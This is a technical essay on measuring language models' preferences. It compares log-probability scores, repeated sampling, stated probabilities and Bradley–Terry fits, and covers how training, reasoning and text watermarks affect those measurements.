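Even if the label always matches the written answer, asking a model a question may not be a good way to measure what it has learned. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two approaches. In the direct approach, they gave a model "The archer released the" and compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as the next word. In the prompted approach, they asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next and scored its answer.

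Hu and Levy ran four experiments on three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, covering word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every comparison. They also agreed less with the models' answers to prompts as the task moved away from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The model may have learned which sentence is grammatical and still be bad at answering questions about grammar.

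Kauf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models. The total log-probability of a sentence separated plausible from implausible sentences well above chance in all their models, while prompts gave inconsistent results. In one case, a prompt did better. On pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B picked the more plausible sentence 84% of the time when asked to choose, but gave it the higher log-probability only 73% of the time. With another prompt, which defined plausibility and asked for "Yes" or "No", the model was right 50% of the time, which is chance.

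Direct probabilities are steadier, but a good prompt can sometimes do better. Without correct answers, an evaluator can't tell which prompts are good.

A label score from a closed model counts as a prompted measure in this comparison because the evaluator asks a question and scores the answer, even though the score consists of log-probabilities. The table shows which measures a closed chat service allows.

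| Measurement | Possible with a closed chat service? |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole sentence "The nanny tutored the boy" | No, because it needs input-token probabilities |
| Probability of "arrow" after "The archer released the" | Only if the model continues the fragment instead of replying to it, and the word is on the top-k list |
| "Which word is more likely, arrow or interview?" | Yes, if both labels are on the list |
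| "Which sentence is more plausible, 1 or 2?" | Yes, if both labels are on the list |

OpenAI no longer returns log-probabilities for supplied text, so evaluators have to compare the two approaches on an open model, and the result may not hold for a closed one.

Direct probabilities wouldn't be enough to establish a model's preferences either, because they also depend on word frequency and sentence length. Kauf and colleagues add that people tend to write about unusual events and leave out obvious ones. A model might give "I prefer tea" a higher probability than "I prefer maté" just because more people write about tea.

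### How training concentrates probability

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. If 60% of writers continue a passage with "yes" and 40% with "no", the model minimizes its average error by giving the two words probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. At this stage, a word's probability is an estimate of how often writers would use it next.

Later training often rewards whole answers, and the incentive changes. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of r_A and "no" earns r_B. If the model writes "yes" with probability p, its average reward is

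p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B

This is highest at p = 1 whenever r_A is larger, however small the difference. Developers often add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, which limits the effect. With the standard form of this penalty, the best solution is

new log-odds = old log-odds + (r_A − r_B) / β

In an invented example, the original split is 60–40, so the old log-odds are 0.41. With a reward difference of 0.4 and a β of 0.1, the new log-odds are 4.41, which gives a score of 0.988. The final score depends on β as well as the reward difference, and an outside evaluator rarely knows which β the developer chose.

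Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how concentrated a model's choice of first token can become. They gave school mathematics problems to Google's Gemma 4 31B and looked at the first word of each solution, such as "First" or "To". They then forced the model to start with either its most likely opening or its 20th most likely, and let it finish normally.

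The instruction-tuned version gave the top opening an average probability of 0.995 and the 20th about 0.0000003. Yet 96.66% of solutions were correct after the top opening and 96.63% after the 20th. The base version, which had not been instruction-tuned, spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% after the top opening to 55.3% after the 20th.

Kim and No also describe how training can produce this pattern. A common method gives every token in a successful solution the same credit, including an opening word that contributed little. The most likely opening appears in more successful solutions than any other, so it gets the most credit and becomes even more likely. In their training runs, the probability of the top opening rose steadily. But the comparison of the two Gemma versions doesn't show which stage of training caused the difference.

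Opening words differ from answer labels, since choosing "agree" over "disagree" changes the content of a reply far more than choosing "First" over "To". The accuracy gap was also larger in another recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, at 6.3 percentage points. Still, the Gemma result shows that a model can give an opening word a probability of 0.995 without any matching difference in the quality of what follows.

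*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found a related problem with labels. A model was told that a coin had a certain chance of landing heads and asked to simulate a flip. Its probabilities for "H" and "T" should have matched the stated chance but were often far from it. When the model wrote a sequence of 30 flips, the share of heads was much closer to the stated chance.

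A score of 0.99 on its own is weak evidence of a strong preference. Suppose later training multiplied all of a model's log-odds by five. A score of 0.72 would become 0.99, although the order of the questions from weakest to strongest preference would stay the same. An evaluator can get a baseline by asking the same model about choices with little at stake, such as two similar products, in both option orders. If the log-odds for those choices are often around 4, a result of 4.6 (a score of 0.99) is not unusual for that model.

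### Four readings of a label score

Suppose a model gives "agree" a score of 0.80 on some statement. The four common interpretations of this score lead to different predictions, so evaluators can test them separately.

| Reading | What a score of 0.80 would mean | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of giving the answer | The model writes "agree" in about 80 of 100 replies at temperature 1 | Count written replies |
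| Confidence that the answer is correct | About 80% of the answers with this score are right | Compare with known answers |
| Prediction of what people would say | About 80% of people agree | Compare with a survey |
| The model's own preference | The model favours the "agree" side in other wordings and in what it does | Change the format and observe its choices |

The first reading, that the score is the model's chance of writing the label at temperature 1 in reply to that prompt, needs the fewest assumptions. It holds if the labels have nearly all the probability and nothing restricts the reply. Thelwall and Yang checked this with ChatGPT's grades for journal articles. For the most common patterns of grades, the token probabilities were fairly close to the percentages in the written answers.

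The second reading works when questions have correct answers. *First Token Probability Guided RAG for Telecom Question Answering* (2025) found that answers with a higher first-token probability were more often right. But a probability of 0.80 may not mean 80% accuracy. Cappelletti and colleagues found that the average gap between probability and accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B with an answer stem was under one percentage point on a science test and 25 points on another test, OpenBookQA.

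Opinion questions have no correct answer, so this reading can't be checked against one. Many survey statements mix fact and opinion. A score of 0.80 for "agree" on "Immigration lowers wages" may reflect the model's estimate of an economic effect, a preference for one side, or both, and the score alone can't show which.

### Scores as predictions of what people would say

Researchers who use models to stand in for survey respondents need the third reading to be correct. Santurkar and colleagues compared the scores of nine models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. They measured how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, which treats "a great deal" as closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general population than any of the models was.

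Models with more training on human feedback were often worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 probability on a single option, including approval of President Biden. Its answers roughly matched the most common ones among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. Asking models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the results only modestly.

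In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and averaged the scores over many option orders. For OpenAI's models, they gave missing labels the same upper limit that Santurkar and colleagues used. The base models' averages were close to an even split on every question, whatever people had answered. GPT-4's scores were the most similar to people's answers, but they were closer to the census results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

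A model whose scores are nearly even will appear most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups had the most evenly divided answers in the same surveys. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched badly, had the least evenly divided answers.

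An even split might be a sensible result on the census questions, because they ask about things like sex and health insurance, which a model doesn't have. But the link between how evenly a group's answers are split and how similar the group seems to the models also appeared in two collections of opinion questions, with about 1,500 and 2,300 questions.

A model can give near-certain answers to individual prompts and still split evenly between two options on average. If it gives 0.99 to whichever option is labeled A, every prompt produces an extreme score, but each option averages 0.50 over both orders. This label preference doesn't fully explain the results for text-davinci-003, because Santurkar and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they shuffled the options.

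Meister and colleagues asked whether models have information about public opinion that doesn't appear in their label scores. They had models simulate the answers of groups such as Democrats or women in three ways: by assigning probabilities to the labels, by writing 30 answers in a row, and by stating the percentage who would choose each option. The table gives the average distance between the simulated and real answers. For example, a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split are 0.39 apart.

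| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Label probabilities, adjusted for temperature | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |
| 30 written answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |

The raw label probabilities scored worse than an even split over the options, which uses no information and would have scored 0.363. GPT-4's stated percentages were much better. On two of the three question sets, they also beat the estimates of people the researchers recruited, scoring 0.204 compared with 0.250.

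Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, which suggests that its scores were in roughly the right order but too extreme. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3 70B, so scores that are too extreme can't be the whole problem for that model.

A defender could argue that the raw scores predict one person's answer rather than the group's percentages. If 60% of a group chooses A, a model that must answer as one member will be right most often if it always picks A. Its score can then be concentrated on A even though 40% of the group chooses something else. Researchers who want the group's percentages should adjust the scores using real survey data or ask the model for the percentages directly.

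### Consistency as evidence of a preference

The fourth reading is the most ambitious, and Santurkar and colleagues reject it for their own results. They write that they do not see models as having opinions, only as reflecting those of the people involved in designing them. Others argue that a model has preferences, in a practical sense, if its choices are consistent with each other and predict what it does, whether or not it has feelings or is conscious.

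Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for that view in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving an animal species, and presented each pair in both orders. They then tried to explain all the choices by giving each outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the gap between the two values into a probability. If a model chose at random, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of values would fit well.

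The fitted values matched the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1% of cases showed circular preferences. The value of a gamble was also close to the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two labels, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

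Critics can answer that a simple rule is enough to produce consistent choices. A model that always chose the option with the more common words would never have circular preferences, because word frequency puts every option in a fixed order. The results for gambles are harder to explain by word frequency, which doesn't determine how to weigh a 10% chance against a 90% chance. But the model was also trained on a great deal of text about how sensible people choose, so it may reproduce their reasoning without that reasoning guiding its other behaviour.

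Forced choices can also create a ranking where the model would normally decline to give one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using a popular political questionnaire with 62 statements. Models gave substantially different answers when the prompt didn't force them to pick an option. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice, how the statements were worded, and whether the models could reply in open text.

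The answer format also affects how often models refuse. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback chose the refusal option as rarely as 1–2% of the time. When Wang, Ma and colleagues asked some of the same questions and read the full replies, the smallest Llama 2 model they tested refused about half. The two studies used different models, so the format doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, if a model usually declines to answer a question, its label score for that question describes behaviour that users would seldom see.

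### Stated choices and behaviour

A score that reflects a preference should help predict what the model does when it isn't asked for its opinion. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models endorsed with the actions they chose in situations involving those values, across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The values and actions often did not match, and the size of the gap varied with the model and the situation.

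Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *The Personality Illusion*. Instruction tuning made models' answers to personality questionnaires more stable and coherent, but those answers didn't reliably predict behaviour in related tasks. Giving a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. The instruction-tuning result is a problem for the argument from consistency, because the answers became more coherent without reliably predicting behaviour.

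Other results support the defenders' view. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment and choose what to read or discuss. Stated preferences and behaviour were reliably correlated, more strongly in some models than in others. But the models' answers to a separate questionnaire about their wellbeing changed when the researchers reworded it.

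These three studies mostly used written answers, so they test label scores only indirectly. A score can show how close a choice was, but it can't make up for a stated choice that doesn't predict what the model does.

The disagreement between defenders and critics therefore depends largely on whether the model ranks options the same way when the format changes. An evaluator could score 50 pairs of options in both orders, ask about the same pairs in open questions, and then give the model tasks it can complete only by picking one option. "Preference" is a reasonable name for the pattern if the model also favors the high-scoring options in its open replies and in the tasks. If it favors them only when it has to write A or B, the evaluator has measured how the model answers that kind of question.

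## Estimating the score when no log-probabilities are returned

Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra return no log-probabilities, so an evaluator sees only their written answers. The evaluator can still get a graded score by repeating a question and counting the answers, asking the model to state a probability, or having it choose between many pairs of options. Each method either requires more queries than reading a list of top-k log-probabilities or measures something different.

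### Counting repeated answers

The most direct substitute is to ask the question n times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count how often each label appears. If a label's true probability is p, its share of the replies has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For log-odds, the margin is about 1.96 / √(n p(1 − p)).

| True probability | Replies | Margin for the score | Margin for the log-odds |
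|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.39 |
| 0.50 | 400 | ±0.05 | ±0.20 |
| 0.90 | 400 | ±0.03 | ±0.33 |
| 0.99 | 400 | ±0.01 | ±0.98 |

Strong preferences are the hardest to measure this way. If the model chooses one label with probability 0.99, only about four of the 400 replies will contain the other label, and reducing the log-odds margin to 0.2 would take about 9,700 replies. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) similarly reports that when a model names one travel destination per call, reliable estimates for the unlikely destinations would take thousands of calls.

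If a label never appears in 300 replies, its probability is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a label with a probability of 1% would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of never appearing. The log-odds against it are then at least 4.6, with no upper limit. A common fix for the zero count is to add half a reply to each label's count, which gives log-odds of 5.3 after 100 unanimous replies and 6.4 after 300, even though only the sample size has changed.

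Comparing two prompts takes more replies than scoring one. The evaluator needs about 770 replies to each prompt to distinguish a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.55.

It makes sense to spread the replies over different wordings and both option orders. With 16 wordings in two orders, 400 replies come to 12 or 13 per prompt, too few to calculate log-odds for each. The evaluator can pool the replies, but the pooled share estimates the average probability rather than the average log-odds. A logistic regression fitted to the individual replies, with a term for the option's slot, can estimate the preference separately from the slot's advantage.

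Counting has some advantages over a top-k list. It works for labels of any length, and the evaluator can count "idle" and "lazy" as one answer. It also shows how often the model refuses or outputs "it depends". The evaluator should report those replies separately and set n to the number of valid replies when calculating the label score.

The main drawback of sampling is cost. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the model's reasoning mode is always on. If a question takes 200 input tokens and each reply takes 300 output tokens, including the reasoning, one reply costs 1.36 cents and 400 replies cost $5.44. A study of 100 questions with 400 replies each costs $544. At the same prices, a log-probability call with one output token would cost 0.16 cents. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by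 Language Models and Humans* (2024) used top-k lists for OpenAI's models because they were cheaper and faster than sampling.

### Sampling settings

Repeated sampling needs a temperature above zero, since at zero every reply should contain the same label. The evaluator also needs to know the temperature. If a model must answer immediately with one of two single-token labels, a label with a probability of 0.80 at T = 1 appears in about 88% of replies at T = 0.7. Multiplying the observed log-odds by 0.7 recovers the original 0.80. There is no such correction when the model reasons first, because temperature then also affects every token of the reasoning.

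*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Five answers can only give shares that are multiples of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.22 for an evenly split question. That may be enough for an average over hundreds of questions, but it gives little information about any one of them.

Recent Claude models run at a fixed temperature. Their replies show how often users would get each label, but the evaluator can't test other temperatures. OpenRouter accepts a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 but ignores it, so an evaluator who requested 0.7 and then corrected for it would introduce an error.

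Another setting, top-p, limits the decoder to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a given total. With top-p at 0.95, a label with a probability of 0.96 is the only one left, so a rival at 0.04 never appears and the 1% limit from 300 replies would be wrong.

### Text watermarks

The formula for the standard error assumes that the replies are independent, and a text watermark can break that assumption. Watermarking replaces the random numbers that choose each token with numbers calculated from a secret key, so that someone with the key can test whether a text came from the model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models whose text is watermarked, including in API replies. Customers of OpenAI's API have to opt in to watermarking (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

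Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, as Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the original method:

1. Calculate a seed from the secret key and the last few tokens, four in their experiments.
2. Draw many candidates for the next token from the model's distribution. Likely tokens may appear several times.
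3. Put the candidates in random pairs. The seed gives each token a score of 0 or 1, the higher score wins, and chance settles ties.
4. Pair the winners again with new scores from the same seed, and continue until one token is left.

Suppose labels A and B each have a probability of 0.5. If the seed favours A in a round, B wins a pair only when both candidates are B, so A's probability rises to 0.75. After two more such rounds, it reaches 0.996. Other seeds favour B just as often, so A's average probability over all seeds is still 0.5. But an evaluator who repeats one prompt may get the same seed every time, and 400 replies could then all contain A. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard configuration reduces the variety between responses.

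The effect can be extreme with other watermarks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that under two common designs, repeating a prompt with the same key always gives the same first token. In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM's default watermark, which uses one of those designs. They asked an open model each trivia question ten times at a temperature of 1. All ten short answers were identical for 36% of questions without the watermark and for 99.9% with it.

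When the model reasoned first, 88% of questions still had ten identical responses with the watermark, compared with 2% without it. Even if their reasoning differs, replies that introduce the label with the same phrase, such as "The answer is", have the same last four tokens and therefore the same seed. Adding a random string to each prompt helped only partly, because vLLM calculates the seed from the reply. 81% of the short-answer questions still had ten identical answers.

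Guo and colleagues also calculate the effect on the margin of error. If c is the chance that two replies share the same random choice at the label, the variance of the label's share is

1 + (n − 1) × c

times as large as it would be with independent replies. With c = 0.1, 400 replies are worth about ten independent ones, and the margin at p = 0.5 is ±0.31 instead of ±0.05. More replies to the same prompt barely help.

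It is unclear how much this affects Claude, because Anthropic hasn't published how it sets or changes its watermark keys. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to copy a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. Only the number's last digit changed between prompts, but the probability of the model's preferred fruit varied by up to 0.57. It varied by up to 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time.

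The watermark is the more likely explanation, though Desyatirikov leaves the question open. After Anthropic added watermarks to the two comparison models, one of them developed a shift of the same size and pattern, with no refusals. The cause is still uncertain because Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, and an open model without a watermark showed a range of 0.59 in a similar test.

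*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) found that a watermark from the same family changed prose no more than a new random seed did. But the paper compared pairs of long texts, so it doesn't show whether hundreds of one-word answers to the same prompt are independent.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by changing the tokens just before the label, for example by having the model write a different random number there each time. The digits may influence the choice, so the numbers should vary widely. With some older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an evaluator can also check for the problem by lowering the temperature to 0.9, because Anthropic says these models' text may not reliably carry the watermark at a non-default temperature. The lower temperature should make answers slightly less varied, so if they become much more varied, the watermark was probably linking the replies.

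### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons first, the label depends on the reasoning, which differs from one reply to the next. The label's overall probability is

P(label) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(label | reasoning)

where the sum runs over every chain of reasoning the model could write. The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, as *ThoughtProbe* (2025) sets out. Nobody can list all the chains, but sampling makes that unnecessary. Each request draws one chain according to its probability and then a label, so the label's share of the replies estimates the whole sum.

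In an invented example, a model chooses between a cheap flight and a fast one. In 60% of replies it reasons mainly about money and then gives "cheap" a probability of 0.98. In the other 40% it reasons mainly about time and gives "cheap" 0.03. The overall probability is

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.60

A log-probability from a single reply would give a probability of 0.98 or 0.03, neither close to 0.60. Averaging log-probabilities read at the end of many chains would need only about 10% fewer replies than counting labels in this example, because nearly all the variation is between chains.

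The probability after a finished chain of reasoning is usually near 0 or 1 because the model has already reached a conclusion, and the label only repeats it. Wang and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4o judge other models' responses and calculating the standard deviation of its probabilities over the possible judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o graded responses separately on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 after a short one. When it chose between two responses, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

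The lost detail often made the judgements worse. When the researchers averaged each model's grades, weighted by probability, skipping the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons across the four models in that study. But the smaller models needed the explanation when choosing directly between two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

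Other measurements are consistent with this. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning concentrated models' probabilities on fewer tokens, including on yes-or-no questions. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models' token-probability scores were 3% to 20% higher in the final answer than in the reasoning. That figure averages over all the words in each part, so it doesn't measure the label alone.

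A label's probability can also change a lot within a single chain. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) stopped a small reasoning model at several points in its reasoning and estimated how often it would answer correctly from each one. Some chains that ended in a wrong answer had passed through points where the model would probably have answered correctly. An evaluator who sees only the final label or its log-probability can't see these changes.

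### Asking the model for a number

Asking the model to state a probability takes only one request. In an early example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3 answers "897" to 952 − 55 and then states a confidence of 61%. The model writes this number as ordinary text, and the number need not match the probability of the tokens in "897".

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, meaning closer to the share of answers that were correct. Later results are mixed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which asking for probabilities for all the possible answers improved calibration on several tests but worsened it for a small Qwen3 model on difficult mathematics problems.

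A well-calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. Alves and Vermeersch compared three scores for their small open model's answers. The "ranking" columns show the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Score | Ranking, main test | Ranking, six other datasets | Calibration error, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
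| Confidence from a separate judging call | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The stated confidence had a low calibration error but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. About 81% of the answers were correct, so a model that always stated 81% would be perfectly calibrated without helping the evaluator tell which answers were right. The model used only eight different confidence values for 10,705 answers, so stated confidence is also a poor way to detect small changes between prompts.

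These results come from one model with 2 billion parameters, and a larger model may judge its own answers better. Alves and Vermeersch left out repeated sampling because of its cost, so their comparison doesn't show whether sampling would beat a stated number.

Meister and colleagues found that stated numbers do better when the task is to predict what groups of people would say. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted the method for that reason. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated and sampled distributions on nine tasks and found that the stated ones were closer to the human data for most general-purpose models.

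Probabilities that a model states when asked are not necessarily a good measure of its own choices. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports that a model asked to name one travel destination at a time kept giving nearly the same answers, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1. When asked for a whole distribution, it spread the probability over about 35 destinations. The paper treats the single answers as the model's pick and the stated distribution as its beliefs about the probabilities. To predict the pick, an evaluator should ask for single answers repeatedly and count them.

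The question has to specify what the number means. "How likely is it that A is correct?", "What percentage of people would choose A?" and "How often would you choose A?" ask for different quantities. Only the last is about the model's own behaviour, and the evaluator can check the reply by sampling. If the model replies 70% but chooses A in 95 of 100 samples, the 70% is a poor estimate of its behaviour.

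### Fitting strengths from paired choices

With many options, an evaluator can offer them two at a time and combine the results. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength s and assumes that

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The log-odds of i over j are then log sᵢ − log sⱼ. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a similar model to choices between outcomes, but theirs also gives each option its own spread.

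Suppose a model compares options A, B and C, with 60 replies for each pair, 30 in each order. A beats B 39 times, B beats C 39 times and A beats C 49 times. That gives A 88 wins, B 60 and C 32. To find the strengths:

1. Start with a strength of 1 for every option.
2. For each option, add up the number of comparisons with each rival divided by the two strengths' sum.
3. Divide the option's wins by that total to get its new strength.
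4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ratios between the strengths stop changing.

The first round gives A a strength of 88 / (60/2 + 60/2) = 1.47, B a strength of 1.00, and C a strength of 0.53. Further rounds bring the strengths to a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1.

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| B over C | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| A over C | 81.7% | 80.0% |

The fitted shares are all within two percentage points of the observed ones, well inside the sampling error. The log-odds of A over B are log 2, or 0.69.

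The fit can estimate a gap that direct comparison can't. If A had beaten C in all 60 replies, the log-odds from that pair alone would be infinite, but the fitted gap between A and C would still be finite as long as B sometimes beat A and C sometimes beat B. That estimate depends on the assumption that a single strength per option explains every comparison.

A fit that gives each option a single strength can't represent circular choices. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 40 times out of 60, every option has 60 wins, so the fit gives all three the same strength. It predicts 50% for every pair, but the observed share is 67%. Evaluators should therefore publish the observed shares next to the fitted ones.

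The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of options. The 37 adjectives in the dialect study would make 666 pairs, which would require 39,960 replies at 60 per pair. An evaluator can use fewer replies per pair or leave out some pairs, as long as the remaining comparisons still connect all the options.

Choosing between two options is also a different task from scoring each one alone. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified the better response 90.5% of the time when it saw both and 88.0% when it graded them separately. When they gave no explanation, three smaller open models did better by grading the responses separately.

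### When the methods disagree

The table shows invented results for a model that is choosing among three flights. All five could be accurate.

| Measurement | Result for flight A | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with reasoning off | 0.80 | Chance that the model answers A immediately |
| Log-probability after one chain of reasoning | 0.99 | Chance of A given that particular reasoning |
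| Share of 400 replies with reasoning on | 0.60 | Chance that a user gets A |
| Stated probability | 0.70 | The model's description of how often it would choose A |
| Bradley–Terry strengths | 0.57 | A's share of the total strength when the model sees two flights at a time |

If the sampled share differs from the immediate log-probability, reasoning probably changes the choice. An evaluator can test this on GPT-6.1 Terra by reading log-probabilities at effort "none" and sampling replies at both "none" and "medium". The sampled shares at "none" should match the log-probabilities. If they don't, the cause may be a sampling setting, a watermark or an error in matching labels, and the evaluator should find it before interpreting the results at "medium".

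The Bradley–Terry share and the sampled share can differ because the other options affect the choice. If the three flights have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A's Bradley–Terry share is 4/7, or 57%, when all three appear together. But if the third flight is almost identical to A, the two may split the replies in a three-way question, leaving A with far less than 57% even though it still beats each rival in pairs.

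The method can also change how models rank. In *BehaviorBench*, the rankings from stated and sampled distributions generally agreed, but Centaur-70B, a model trained on data about human behaviour, came second by sampled distribution and last by stated distribution.
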